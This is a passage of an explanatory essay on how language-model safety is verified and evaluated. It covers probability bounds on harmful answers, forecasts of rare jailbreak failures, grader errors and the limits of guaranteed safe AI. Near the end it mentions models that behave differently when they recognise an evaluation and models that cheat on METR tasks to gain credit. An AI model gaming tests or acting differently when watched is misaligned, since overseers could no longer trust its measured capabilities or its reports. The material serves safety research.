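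Within those limits, the results for GPT-2 are mostly unfavourable. Both the proved upper bounds on δ and the lower bounds from attacks rise in later layers, so loose bounds don't fully explain the poor results. Training one replacement network to be easier to verify cut its proved bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably survived a rewording. GPT-2 itself is probably part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. Some of those changes may be harmless, because a different word can call for a different continuation.

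### The chance of a harmful answer

A model that picks tokens at random can refuse a request many times and then comply. For a fixed prompt x, the probability of a complete answer y₁, y₂, …, y_L is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁).

A language model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers would give the exact chance of harm, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 and answers of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, too many to check. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explore only a small part of the tree. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a lower bound on the chance of harm.

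Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 2% of the time, and after that word gives a harmful instruction 10% of the time. The chance of harm is then at least 0.2%, whatever the other possible answers contain. This lower bound is valid even if the search uses unreliable methods to decide where to look. Nazeri and colleagues find a direction in the model's internal values that makes harmful tokens more likely and use it to steer the search, but they calculate the bound from the original model's probabilities.

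Random sampling gives a lower bound above zero only if at least one sample is harmful. In one example, sampling found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, so a model that passes at one temperature may fail at another.

A lower bound on the probability of harm can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. That requires an upper bound, which a search can also supply. If the search has found complete, harmless answers with a total probability of 99%, the chance of harm is at most 1%. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a related tool, *BEAVER* (2025), that systematically explores a model's possible outputs for "prefix-closed" constraints. Once the beginning of an answer breaks such a constraint, no continuation can satisfy it, so the search can abandon that branch at the first violation.

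Nazeri and colleagues make a similar assumption about harm. The assumption always holds for a list of banned words, but it can fail when an answer quotes a harmful-looking sentence and then refutes it. A person or a model must also label each answer. When the labeler is another neural network, as it often is, the bound is sound only for what that network labels harmful. The bound also holds for only one prompt.

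### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users may send it billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the failures that will appear only at the larger scale. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even when every answer in the test was acceptable.

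They then estimate how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts:

1. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to reach it.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

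A straight line is reasonable because statistical theory predicts this pattern among the most extreme values of many distributions. In the following made-up example, −ln p halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A developer who tries 1,000 prompts once each might well see no failures, but should expect 100,000 similar prompts to include one that causes a failure more than a third of the time.

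Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from Anthropic, using prompts that another model had written to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which requires far less computation than sampling many answers. When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

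Over a wider range of test sizes, including tests of only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these two figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

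A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by sampling whole answers and checking them for a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Many prompts that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can also pose a large risk together. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 prompts.

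Nazeri and colleagues correctly object that such forecasts come without guarantees. Nobody has bounded how often the straight-line forecasts will be wrong, whereas a confidence limit from random sampling fails with a known maximum probability. They also write that the approach considers randomness only in the choice of prompts, not in the answers. That seems unfair, since an elicitation probability measures how answers to one prompt vary.

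Forecasts are more vulnerable to a change in the prompts because they assume that users will send prompts from the same distribution as the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates that assumption. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, so extrapolating from a thousand prompts to billions assumes that the fitted line stays straight far beyond the range they tested.

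### What a failed attempt shows

Developers also run evaluations to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system. A genuine success settles the question, as a counterexample does, but a failed run doesn't rule out the ability, because a different attempt might have worked.

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. Evaluators can rewrite the prompt, give the model tools such as a web browser or a program that runs its code, allow more time, or train it further on similar tasks. They can also try again. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success, which may be enough for someone trying to break into a system.

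If a model fails fifty times in a row, the zero-failure bound supports an upper limit of about 6% on its success rate, but only for the prompt, tools and settings in the test. Searching for better prompts makes a failure more informative, though Jones and colleagues note that such a search can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place, or find one so rare that it would never occur in use. If a model can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during one, a pass is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

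A failed evaluation therefore leaves the answer unknown, and developers report this in different ways. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It classed the model as Critical the following month. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

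OpenAI's August wording corresponds to "unknown" and Anthropic's to "holds", which no number of failed runs can prove. To conclude "holds", a developer has to judge that the elicitation was good enough and that the model performed well short of the threshold. That judgement can be reasonable, and a developer that never made it would have to treat every model as dangerous. But if the judgement is wrong, the developer may miss a violation, whereas "cannot rule out" risks only a false alarm.

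### When the grader is wrong

Even a successful run depends on the grader, the program or person that decides whether the model did the task. This is the oracle problem again. A grader can make the model look less capable than it is by rejecting a correct solution, or more capable by accepting a wrong one.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, grades each solution by running tests on the code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. But it would be wrong to apply the 59.4% to those tasks, because OpenAI had picked the ones on which such flaws were most likely to show up.

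Tests can also be too easy to pass. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the only tests are the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 7, 9]. A function that returns the last number passes both.

The graders that Jones and colleagues used can miss harmful answers and count harmless ones. One counts only a particular harmful sentence, and they acknowledge that it misses the same instructions in other words. Another counts every answer that contains a keyword for the substance, so it would also count a refusal that mentioned the keyword.

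Which of these errors is worse depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company choosing a programming assistant may lose money if the grader accepts broken code. In a test for dangerous capabilities, rejecting correct solutions is more worrying because it can hide an ability the model has. Meyer described the same duality for dead code.

Scoring is especially difficult when a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, but the choice of scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than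 20.

Someone who wants to know how much work the model can take over should count cheating as failure, since the work isn't done. The choice is less clear for a safety evaluation, because a model that cheats successfully has found and used a weakness in the test, which may itself be a dangerous skill, and it might also have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. A single time horizon is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the rule for scoring cheating and the number of runs it affected.

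### Whether guarantees are attainable

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that developers of sufficiently capable or dangerous systems should have to demonstrate that those systems are safe, as the operators of critical infrastructure do. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the modeled world. The paper claims that research along these lines could plausibly deliver guarantees without making systems uncompetitive.

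One objection comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a guard must block exactly those answers that contain a program that would delete a user's files. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would do this. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that an exact guard is impossible for any undecidable policy if the model can produce every possible text. Sound guards still exist, but each blocks infinitely many acceptable answers. If a sound guard blocked only finitely many, one could list them as exceptions, and the guard and the list together would decide the undecidable policy.

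A guard can be useful despite this theorem, because even one that blocks infinitely many acceptable programs can allow all the ones people need. If answers have a maximum length, the number of possible answers is finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, although nobody could build one by listing 10⁴⁷⁰ answers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that engineers have verified an entire operating-system kernel despite the same theorem, because they needed a proof about one program rather than a procedure for all programs.

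Scale is a more serious objection for now. The proofs by Gross and colleagues about a one-layer model lose most of their strength when shortened, and Ladner and Althoff can't yet propagate a set of prompts through GPT-2. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* nevertheless predicts that progress in abstract interpretation will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) turns to the theory of automata, simpler machines that mathematicians understand much better. A proof about an automaton would apply to a language model only if someone also bounded the difference between the two. Ladner and Althoff face the same difficulty with replacement networks.

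Even a much faster verifier would still need a model of the world and a specification. The model can be wrong, as it can for robots with safety certificates, and for a language model it would have to include how people react to what they read. Nobody has an exact specification of a harmless conversation. The methods that calculate the chance of harm and those that forecast it both rely on a classifier, a keyword or a person to determine what counts as harmful.

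Checking a language model's output instead of the model itself offers the best prospect of a guarantee. If the model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a small, trusted checker can accept or reject the proof, however the model found it. The self-proving models that find greatest common divisors work this way, and the checking doesn't become harder as the model grows. This approach suits software, mathematics and control systems whose rules engineers can write down. For medical advice or open-ended conversation, evaluations and statistical estimates are likely to remain the main evidence for a long time.
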